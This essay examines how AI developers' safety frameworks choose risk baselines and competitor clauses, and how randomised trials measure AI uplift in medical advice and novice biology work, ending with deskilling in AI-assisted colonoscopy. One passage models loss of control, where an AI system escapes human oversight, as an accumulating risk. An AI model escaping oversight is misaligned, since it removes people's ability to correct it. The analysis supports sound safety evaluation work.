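Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mixes baselines in a similar way. One threshold concerns models that let a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist whom it would otherwise need. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's earlier definition of its third safety level, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, used search engines and textbooks as the baseline. But the current policy also includes a post-AI comparison, "marginal risk analysis", which it defines as an argument that Anthropic's own risks are relatively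 lower given those that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

Meta's framework of February 2025 has the most demanding test. As Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two developers release models that would each enable the same attack, neither model meets the test, because the attack could still happen with the other one, even though it would have been impossible without both. Likewise, Alice's total harm in the theft of Bob's golf clubs was zero because Eve was ready to rob him.

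Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies its test in practice. They compare the general problem to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine owner could argue that its precautions would have changed nothing. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable anyway.

### Competitor clauses

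Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Such a clause could let a company lower its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker.

A clause in OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported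 in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still used the framework to classify the company's newest model.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence from version 3.0, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates to 22 September 2025, but still maintains that some safeguards reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind also says that it may adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

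Anthropic has changed its position the most. In 2023 it would have loosened its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, arguing that its own contribution to the risk would be small. It rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

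Under version 3.4, if Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal risk analysis to go ahead, it must publish an explanation of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the analysis plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

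Competitors' conduct can also raise Anthropic's standards. If all competitors with models able to automate AI research have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay its own models of this kind until it matches those measures. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will also delay them until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has that lead.

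### Why total risk can rise

A company that lowers its safeguards under such a clause has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that the total risk will stay about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed a threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Judging a competitor's model is harder, because competitors keep some safeguards secret and a company under commercial pressure may be too ready to believe that its competitors are careless.

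Total harm can rise even with perfect information. Accident harms, such as those from dangerous health advice, grow with the number of people exposed. Suppose a careless company's chatbot has 1 million users and injures 1 in 10,000 of them, while a careful company's chatbot has 4 million users and injures 1 in 100,000. The first injures 100 people and the second 40, for a total of 140. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to the careless company's level, its chatbot injures 400 people. The total rises by 360 to 500, even though the chatbot is no more dangerous than one already on the market.

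The clause makes more sense for misuse, because another company's refusals may not stop a terrorist who already has a cooperative model. But Williams and colleagues point out that this depends on several assumptions. The terrorist has to know that the careless company's model will help him, and he has to be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues consider both assumptions questionable. He might instead try the most famous model, or the one he already uses. The модels must also not complement each other, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely, since two models with different strengths could together enable an attack that neither could alone.

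For loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, they give the example of one risky model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. A second such model could roughly double that probability. If the risks are independent, ten such models have a 9.6% chance of causing at least one event. Withdrawing any one of them would lower that figure by less than one percentage point, so each developer could describe its marginal risk as small.

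Comparing a model with competitors' current models also ignores how competitors react. It captures the direct effect of lowering one's safeguards but leaves out the indirect effect through other companies' decisions. If one company's change lets the next company lower its own safeguards, the omitted effect could be the larger one. Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everybody. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the careless developer limits how far it can follow, but that limit still depends on what the careless developer does.

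### How small increases accumulate

Risk can also grow without any company breaking its own rules. Suppose that each developer may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk left by the previous release, and that every release adds exactly 5%. After *n* releases:

risk = starting risk × 1.05ⁿ

After 20 releases, the risk is about 2.65 times the starting level, although every release passed the test. If the chance of a catastrophe started at 1% a year, it is now 2.65%. Four developers that each released five models a year would reach 20 releases in twelve months.

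The test fails because the baseline rises with each release. If assessors compared every model with the starting level and allowed a total increase of 50%, they would stop the ninth release because it would bring the total to 55%. A moving baseline also rewards developers for taking smaller steps. A single upgrade that added 10.25% would fail the 5% test, but the same upgrade released in two stages of 5% each would pass.

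Real releases won't all add the same amount of risk, and better defences, such as faster vaccine production, might reduce it between releases. The arithmetic shows only that limiting the risk each release adds doesn't limit the total. Alaga and Chen also warn that, with post-AI baselines, each model may appear incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

### The defenders' reply

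Defenders of competitor baselines reply that refusing to release a model prevents little harm if an equivalent is freely available. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a developer has published one, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove many of its safeguards. If another company spends heavily to protect an equivalent model from theft, thieves can still download the open one for free. Williams and colleagues write that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies take open models into account when they set security measures, but they find it less clear whether the same applies to other safeguards.

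This reply is a better justification for weaker protection against theft than for weaker protection of ordinary users. A person who asks a popular chatbot about her chest pain isn't looking for the most dangerous model, and the existence of a worse one doesn't protect her.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company's first policy had committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP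 v3.0*.

Anthropic and its critics both rely on an indirect effect through competitors, but disagree about its sign. Anthropic expects competitors to take advantage if it holds back, while Williams and colleagues fear that competitors will follow Anthropic if it lowers its standards. Each prediction could be true of some competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes has not yet arisen, so there is no direct evidence for its prediction.

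The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now firmly commits to safety only when it is in the lead, and that no rule in the policy prevents it from releasing an unsafe model. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it may also pause in other circumstances, but it did not promise to.

Companies can sometimes pause development even when their competitors don't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. These accounts weaken the claim that a leading developer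 can't act until its competitors do, though they don't prove that the pause made the world safer.

The weakest part of the defence is the assumption that other companies' risks are unavoidable. Any one company may be unable to avoid them, but a government can reduce them by regulating all the companies. A competitor baseline may therefore be reasonable for a developer deciding alone but wrong for a regulator.

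### Proposed remedies

The easiest remedy is for developers to say which baseline they used. Alaga and Chen recommend this, along with more openness about what contributes to the risk.

A fixed baseline date would stop the drift in the 5% example, because assessors would compare the twentieth release with the same world as the first. Some of OpenAI's thresholds already use 2021 tools as the baseline, and some of Anthropic's use 2023 models. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to recreate over time, because search engines now include AI answers and people who have used chatbots for years may no longer search as they did in 2021. A fixed baseline also doesn't show whether the latest model adds to the risk once many models are over the threshold. Assessors need both a fixed baseline and a current one if they want to know how far the risk has risen and how much one release adds.

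Somebody also has to track the aggregate risk. Alaga and Chen want developers to be ready to reduce it by the time it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if it considers its marginal contribution small. The European code requires signatories to set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. But limits on individual developers don't cap the aggregate risk, as in the example of ten models that each carry a 1% risk. Williams and colleagues consider a gradual rise in that risk especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors it.

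Common standards would address the competitive pressure directly, because companies that take more precautions would not fall behind for doing so. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI called in September 2026 for international standards with agreed baselines for how rigorous safeguards should be. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on capability, and each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross one.

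OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores from different labs are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

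## Measuring the total effect by randomising access

Once an assessor has chosen a baseline, the most reliable way to measure a system's total effect is to randomise who gets access to it. Researchers often call such a trial a human uplift study. The name is slightly misleading. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" implies an improvement, but access can also have no effect or make people do worse.

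### How an access trial works

In a trial of the medical chatbot, the researchers would ask each volunteer about her medical knowledge and her experience with AI, since both could affect how well she does. A computer would then assign her at random to the chatbot group or the control group. In a small trial, chance can put most of the experienced AI users in one group, so researchers often sort the volunteers by experience first and randomise within each category.

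The researchers also choose the baseline by letting the control group use either whatever its members would use at home or only tools without AI. Everything else should be the same for both groups, including the tasks, the time allowed and, as far as possible, the screen layout. Graders shouldn't know which group produced the results.

At the end, the researchers compare everyone assigned to the chatbot group, including volunteers who never opened the chatbot, with everyone assigned to the control group. This is an intention-to-treat analysis. Counting only the people who used the chatbot can give the wrong answer, because they differ from the people who didn't. Suppose that the chatbot is useless, that half the volunteers in each group are careful and answer 60% of questions correctly, and that the other half are careless and answer 40% correctly. If only the careful ones open the chatbot,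 its users score 60% and the control group scores 50%, so the chatbot appears to add 10 percentage points. The full chatbot group scores 50%, the same as the control group.

Intention-to-treat analysis also suits a health service deciding whether to offer the chatbot. The service can't make anyone use the chatbot, so it needs an estimate that includes the people who ignore the offer.

The opposite problem is leakage, where people in the control group use AI although they aren't supposed to. This is likely in online studies because anyone can open a chatbot in another window. If the chatbot has the same effect on everybody who uses it, then:

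measured difference = effect of use × (share of chatbot group using it − share of control group using it)

Suppose that using the chatbot raises a person's chance of choosing the right treatment from 40% to 50%. If 80% of the chatbot group and 30% of the control group use it, 48% of the chatbot group and 43% of the control group will choose correctly. The measured difference is 5 points, half the effect of use. The trial would need about four times as many people to detect this difference as reliably as a 10-point one, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

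Researchers who know how many people used the chatbot can divide the 5 points by 0.5 to get the original 10. When the effect varies between people, the result is the average effect on those who use the chatbot if the trial gives it to them and don't otherwise. The calculation assumes that being assigned to a group affects people only by changing whether they use the chatbot, and that nobody uses it because the trial withheld it. It also requires people to report their use honestly, and those who broke the rules have a reason not to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the calculation as a check on the intention-to-treat result, not as a substitute for it.

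### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial close to the imaginary one, with 1,298 adults in the UK. They published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they based it on.

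Three groups had help from a large language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the model users at choosing an action and better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times theirs, and ratios from 1.45 to 2.13 fit the data reasonably well (the 95% confidence interval).

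The trial also gives some evidence about whether chatbots keep people away from doctors. Bean and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how urgently people thought they needed care, and all the groups tended to underestimate the urgency. But participants were answering questions about invented illnesses, so their choices may not reflect whether they would cancel a real appointment.

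In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario. Participants then left many of those correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in participants' answers were correct. So participants were only slightly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had picked at random.

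Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those 16 participants supplied more later. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story, describes two participants with the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told that person to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model advised lying down in a dark room.

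Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what a patient first says and a well-formed medical case the "preformulation gap". It cites a 1975 study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new patients from the referral letter and the patient's history, and their diagnosis agreed with the final one in 66 cases. A test that starts from a complete written case leaves out the questioning.

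Two details of Bean and colleagues' method limit how far their result applies to a health service. Everyone in the three AI groups had to use the model at least once per scenario, so the trial measured the effect of using a model, not of being offered one. The analysis also left out 101 people who dropped out after the initial survey, but each group lost between 20 and 30 people, so dropouts are unlikely to account for the difference.

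### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were old by the time the results appeared. According to CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had phased out the model used in the trial and that its current models were significantly better at answering health questions.

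That doesn't settle whether people would now do better with them. The tested models already named a relevant condition in almost every case when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could hardly help there, though their advice on what to do had more room to improve. To help people identify conditions, a newer model would have to ask better questions and explain its answers more clearly. It might do both, but only another trial with people can show whether they do better with it.

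Later trials have not yet shown whether people do better with AI than without it. Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a study in which 13,917 people each used one of five agents based on Gemini Flash 2.0. Comparing the agents shows which works best, but not whether any of them is better than no AI. A trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China is closer to what is needed. According to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the trial compared AI help with ordinary internet search, had 6,360 participants, and finished in July 2025. The results do not seem to have been published.

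Researchers can also randomise real patients when a doctor remains involved. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot that takes a patient's history and writes a report for a specialist. The doctor's involvement makes the trial safer, but less informative about people who consult a chatbot instead of a doctor. Bean and colleagues plan to repeat their study in other countries and languages, and over time.

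### Two trials of dangerous knowledge

Safety evaluators face the same problem when they assess whether AI could help somebody make a biological weapon. In February 2026, two groups published studies of how much AI helps novices with biology that could be misused. Both used frontier models from around mid-2025, but their results were very different.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices answered about 5% correctly with the internet but no AI, and over 17% with AI. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, which slightly overstates the improvement, since accuracy was about 3.5 times as high.

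Only part of the study was randomised. Ten participants, who did most of the shorter tasks, alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. This usefully compares each person with herself, but what she learns on one task may help her on the next. The researchers also couldn't rule out that people used AI elsewhere when they weren't supposed to, although most of the ten were paid by the hour and had little reason to cheat.

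AI-assisted novices outscored experts without AI on three of the four sets of questions that allowed the comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The advantage over novices without AI also depended on what materials those novices had. On one long task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and people without AI scored 58% while people with AI scored 53%, a difference that was not significant.

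*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested work in a physical laboratory instead. The researchers randomised 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the control group, the researchers blocked AI, including AI summaries in search engines, on both the devices and the network.

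The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

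The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With the low rate they saw in the control group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect on completing the tasks, but it can't show that AI made no difference.

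Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical model that combined the tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the control group's, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that AI helped at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the main comparison proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than one planned beforehand.

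The trial also shows that who is included in the analysis can change whether a result is statistically significant. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, which passed the threshold (P = 0.025). But people decided whether to keep attending after they had been working with or without AI, so the regular attenders in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Neither result meets the stricter threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI.

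Leakage was probably too small to matter in this trial. Only 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI, in at most a quarter of the sessions, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusion.

AI plausibly helps novices less with laboratory work than with biology tasks on a screen. Laboratory work takes manual skill, and both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource. But the two studies' results are closer than they look. With a control accuracy of 5%, Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to success being roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times as likely with AI, and the bottom of that range just overlaps with the top of Hong and colleagues'. A larger laboratory trial could still find a substantial effect.

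### Why testing the model alone can mislead

A component test, such as a benchmark, measures what a model can do without a user. In practice a user decides what to ask, which answers to believe and how to act on them, so her performance can be better or worse than the model's.

| Task | Models alone | People using models |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition (Bean and colleagues) | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
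| Choosing the right course of action (Bean and colleagues) | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |
| LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 42.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult short questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.7% | 27.8% |

In most of these rows the model did better without the person. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with AI beat even the best model working alone, which scored 21.1%. An evaluator who tested only the models would have underestimated what people could do with them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for the exam early. But their suggested explanation is reasonable. A person can question several models for hours, compare their answers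 and notice mistakes, whereas a benchmark usually gives a model one attempt.

Measuring the effect of access also requires the score of people without AI, which neither column gives. On the pathogen test, people without AI scored 10.4%, so AI made a large difference even though its users did no better than the models alone. In the medical trial, people without AI did at least as well as people with it, so users did not benefit from AI despite the models' high scores. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish the scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, along with the uncertainty.

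Bean and colleagues tried two more realistic component tests that would be cheaper than a trial with real users, but neither reproduced the results from real users. First they gave the models 236 questions from a medical exam benchmark on the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Then they replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios.

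Component tests can also exaggerate harm. After OpenAI launched a consumer health feature in January 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported how well the feature judged the urgency of prepared cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) used rewritten cases to argue that errors in judging urgency depend partly on how the test presents a case. A model that fails an exam-style question might give safe advice to a user who describes the same symptoms in their own words. Neither study involved users, so neither can show how many people would be harmed.

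### Limits of access trials

Participants in a trial may behave differently from people using the system in everyday life. CNA Lifestyle quotes Ethan Goh, who leads a research group on AI evaluation at Stanford, as saying that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented case. Someone in real pain may describe it more carefully, or may be too frightened to think clearly, so it is hard to tell which way this biases the result.

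The problem is worse for terrorism. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says it is probably impossible to recruit a representative group. Most of Hong and colleagues' participants were undergraduates, who worked alone and only during set hours. A terrorist group could spend years on the work, recruit people with some training, and give the task to its most capable member. The average result among volunteers is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results that way.

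Trials also go out of date. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial in which Claude 3 gave 30 experts no significant uplift. It also lists a later trial in which participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks and participants differed, so these results don't establish a trend, but they show why an old negative result is weak reassurance about a new model.

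Keeping the same version of a model throughout a trial makes the result easier to interpret but ties it to a model that may be obsolete by publication. Hong and colleagues instead let participants use new models as companies released them, including GPT-5, which came out about two weeks before the trial ended. Users also change as more people learn how to work with AI. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who work on such studies and describes emerging solutions, including shared libraries of tasks that would make trials quicker to repeat.

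No trial can measure a rare catastrophe directly. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a biological attack in a given year, and that access to AI doubles the risk. In a trial with a million people in each group, researchers would expect one attack without AI and two with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. No ethics committee would approve such a trial anyway, because researchers would have to wait to see who attacked.

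Researchers therefore measure a task that stands in for the harm, but how closely the two are connected is uncertain. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants did the tasks separately, so even completing every task would not have shown that someone could carry out an attack. Someone who failed within eight weeks might also have succeeded with more time. Estimating the probability of an attack from the task results requires a separate risk model. Medical trials have a milder version of this problem, since they measure correct answers about invented patients as a substitute for better health. A short trial of individual users also misses any gradual loss of skill and any effect on people who never used the system.

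*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a result without claiming too much, with blanks for the population, the kind of access, the effect and its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. Filled in for the laboratory trial, it would read roughly like this: among 153 novices near Boston, 5.2% of those given access to mid-2025 models for eight weeks completed three laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had the internet without AI, and the true ratio could plausibly lie between 0.24 and 2.62.

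## Effects that trials of single users miss

When researchers give a chatbot to some patients and withhold it from others, they usually assume that one patient's access does not affect another's health. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. It is often reasonable, since a patient who asks a chatbot about her rash does not affect anyone else's skin by doing so.

The assumption can fail in a small town with one clinic. Suppose half the residents get the chatbot and cancel so many appointments that the clinic cuts its opening hours. Everybody now waits longer to see a doctor, including the control group. If the longer waits harm both groups equally, researchers who compare the groups will find no sign of the harm. If the clinic keeps its hours instead, people in the control group can take the appointments that chatbot users gave up. Their health improves, which makes the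 chatbot look worse than it is.

Harm can also reach the control group through the people who provide a service. A doctor who uses AI for half her patients may get worse at treating the other half without it. Markets spread effects further, for example when new data centres push up the price of electricity for people who have never used a chatbot.

### Four contrasts

Researchers who study vaccines have long had to deal with interference, because a vaccine also protects people who don't get it. Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, defined four effects for such cases. In the simplest version, they depend on three averages:

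- *a* is the average outcome among users, in places that have the system.
- *b* is the average outcome among non-users in the same places.
- *c* is the average outcome in places where nobody has the system.

If *p* is the share of people who use the system in the places that have it, then:

direct = *a* − *b*

spillover = *b* − *c*

total = *a* − *c*

overall = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* − *c*

Hudgens and Halloran call the second of these the "indirect" effect, but "spillover" avoids confusion with effects that pass through a mediator.

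For example, suppose that 10% of people catch an infection in towns without a vaccine. In towns where half the people are vaccinated, 2% of the vaccinated and 6% of the unvaccinated catch it. The direct contrast is a fall of 4 percentage points (from 6% to 2%), and the spillover is also a fall of 4 points (from 10% to 6%), for a total of 8 points for a vaccinated person. The overall contrast is a fall of 6 points, because the average risk in the vaccinating towns is 4%. This equals the spillover plus *p* (here 0.5) times the direct contrast, since the spillover reaches everyone in those towns but only half of them get the vaccine.

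Hudgens and Halloran's names for these effects are easy to misread. A health service that asks for the total effect of adopting a system wants to know what will happen to all its patients, which they call the overall effect. Their total effect covers only the users. Their direct effect is the whole difference between users and non-users in the same place, whether or not it passes through a mediator. Calling the four quantities "contrasts" helps to distinguish this vocabulary from that of mediation analysis.

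An ordinary trial in one place estimates the direct contrast, *a* − *b*. If the system harms non-users, their worse outcomes shift this difference in the system's favour, so the more it harms them, the better it looks in the trial. Leakage normally pulls the measured difference towards zero, but spillover can move it in either direction.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any that she finds. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of her examinations in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Several companies sell AI systems that mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen during the examination.

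Four Polish centres introduced one of these systems at the end of 2021, as part of a trial in which the software switched on or off automatically by date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the centres' records to examine whether doctors who regularly worked with AI got worse at working without it (deskilling). The study compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after it, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the system arrived so that the doctors could get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

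Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4%) and in 186 of 734 with it (25.3%). Budzyń and colleagues didn't use Hudgens and Halloran's framework, so the mapping below is only an illustration based on their counts.

| Contrast | Examinations compared | Detection rates | Difference in percentage points |
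|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | With AI and without AI, both after its introduction | 25.3% − 22.4% | +2.9 |
| Spillover | Without AI, after and before | 22.4% − 28.4% | −6.0 |
| Total | With AI after, and without AI before | 25.3% − 28.4% | −3.1 |
| Overall | All examinations after, and all before | 23.95% − 28.43% | about −4.5 |

In the before-and-after figures, the doctors did worse with the AI on than they had before it was introduced, and worse still with it off. An analyst who looked only at the period after the introduction would conclude that the AI helped, because the doctors did better with it on than off.

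If the fall was real and AI caused it, it also casts doubt on earlier trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Yuichi Mori, the Polish study's senior author, suggests in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that regular exposure to AI may have made the doctors in such trials worse at unassisted examinations. Part of the 8-point advantage would then come from worse performance in the control group. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors who did the unassisted examinations had been using AI.

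### How far the Polish figures can be trusted

Only the direct contrast comes from something like random allocation, and Zhou finds it unclear whether that allocation covered every patient in the later group. The direct contrast is also imprecise, since a simple calculation that treats the examinations as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1.5 to +7.5 points. For the total contrast, Budzyń and colleagues report that the adjusted odds of detection with AI were 0.80 times the earlier odds, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.02. Because this interval includes 1, the data are compatible with AI-assisted examinations having been as good as the earlier ones.

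The spillover is statistically clearer (95% confidence interval −10.5 to −1.6 points), but it depends on a non-randomised before-and-after comparison. On 1 January 2022, shortly after the AI was introduced, Poland suspended its screening programme. The centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59. Younger patients would be expected to have fewer adenomas, since the doctors found them in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but in only 14.8% of those under 60.

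Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of detection after the introduction were still 0.69 times what they had been before. But they could not adjust for information missing from the records, which included the reason for the examination for 37% of the patients and the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Doctors with nearly twice as many examinations to do may have hurried, and withdrawal times would have helped to show whether they did.

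The fall was also uneven across centres. The highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), though with numbers this small the study could have missed a real difference.

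van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the finding but dispute that it is necessarily bad. They call it skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest, such as inspecting hidden corners of the bowel. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI switched off.

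The recommendation is sensible whether or not deskilling occurred. But the Polish data don't show that the doctors turned their attention to anything more useful, and the detection rate with AI was, if anything, lower than before. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not settle them.

### Two studies that found no deskilling

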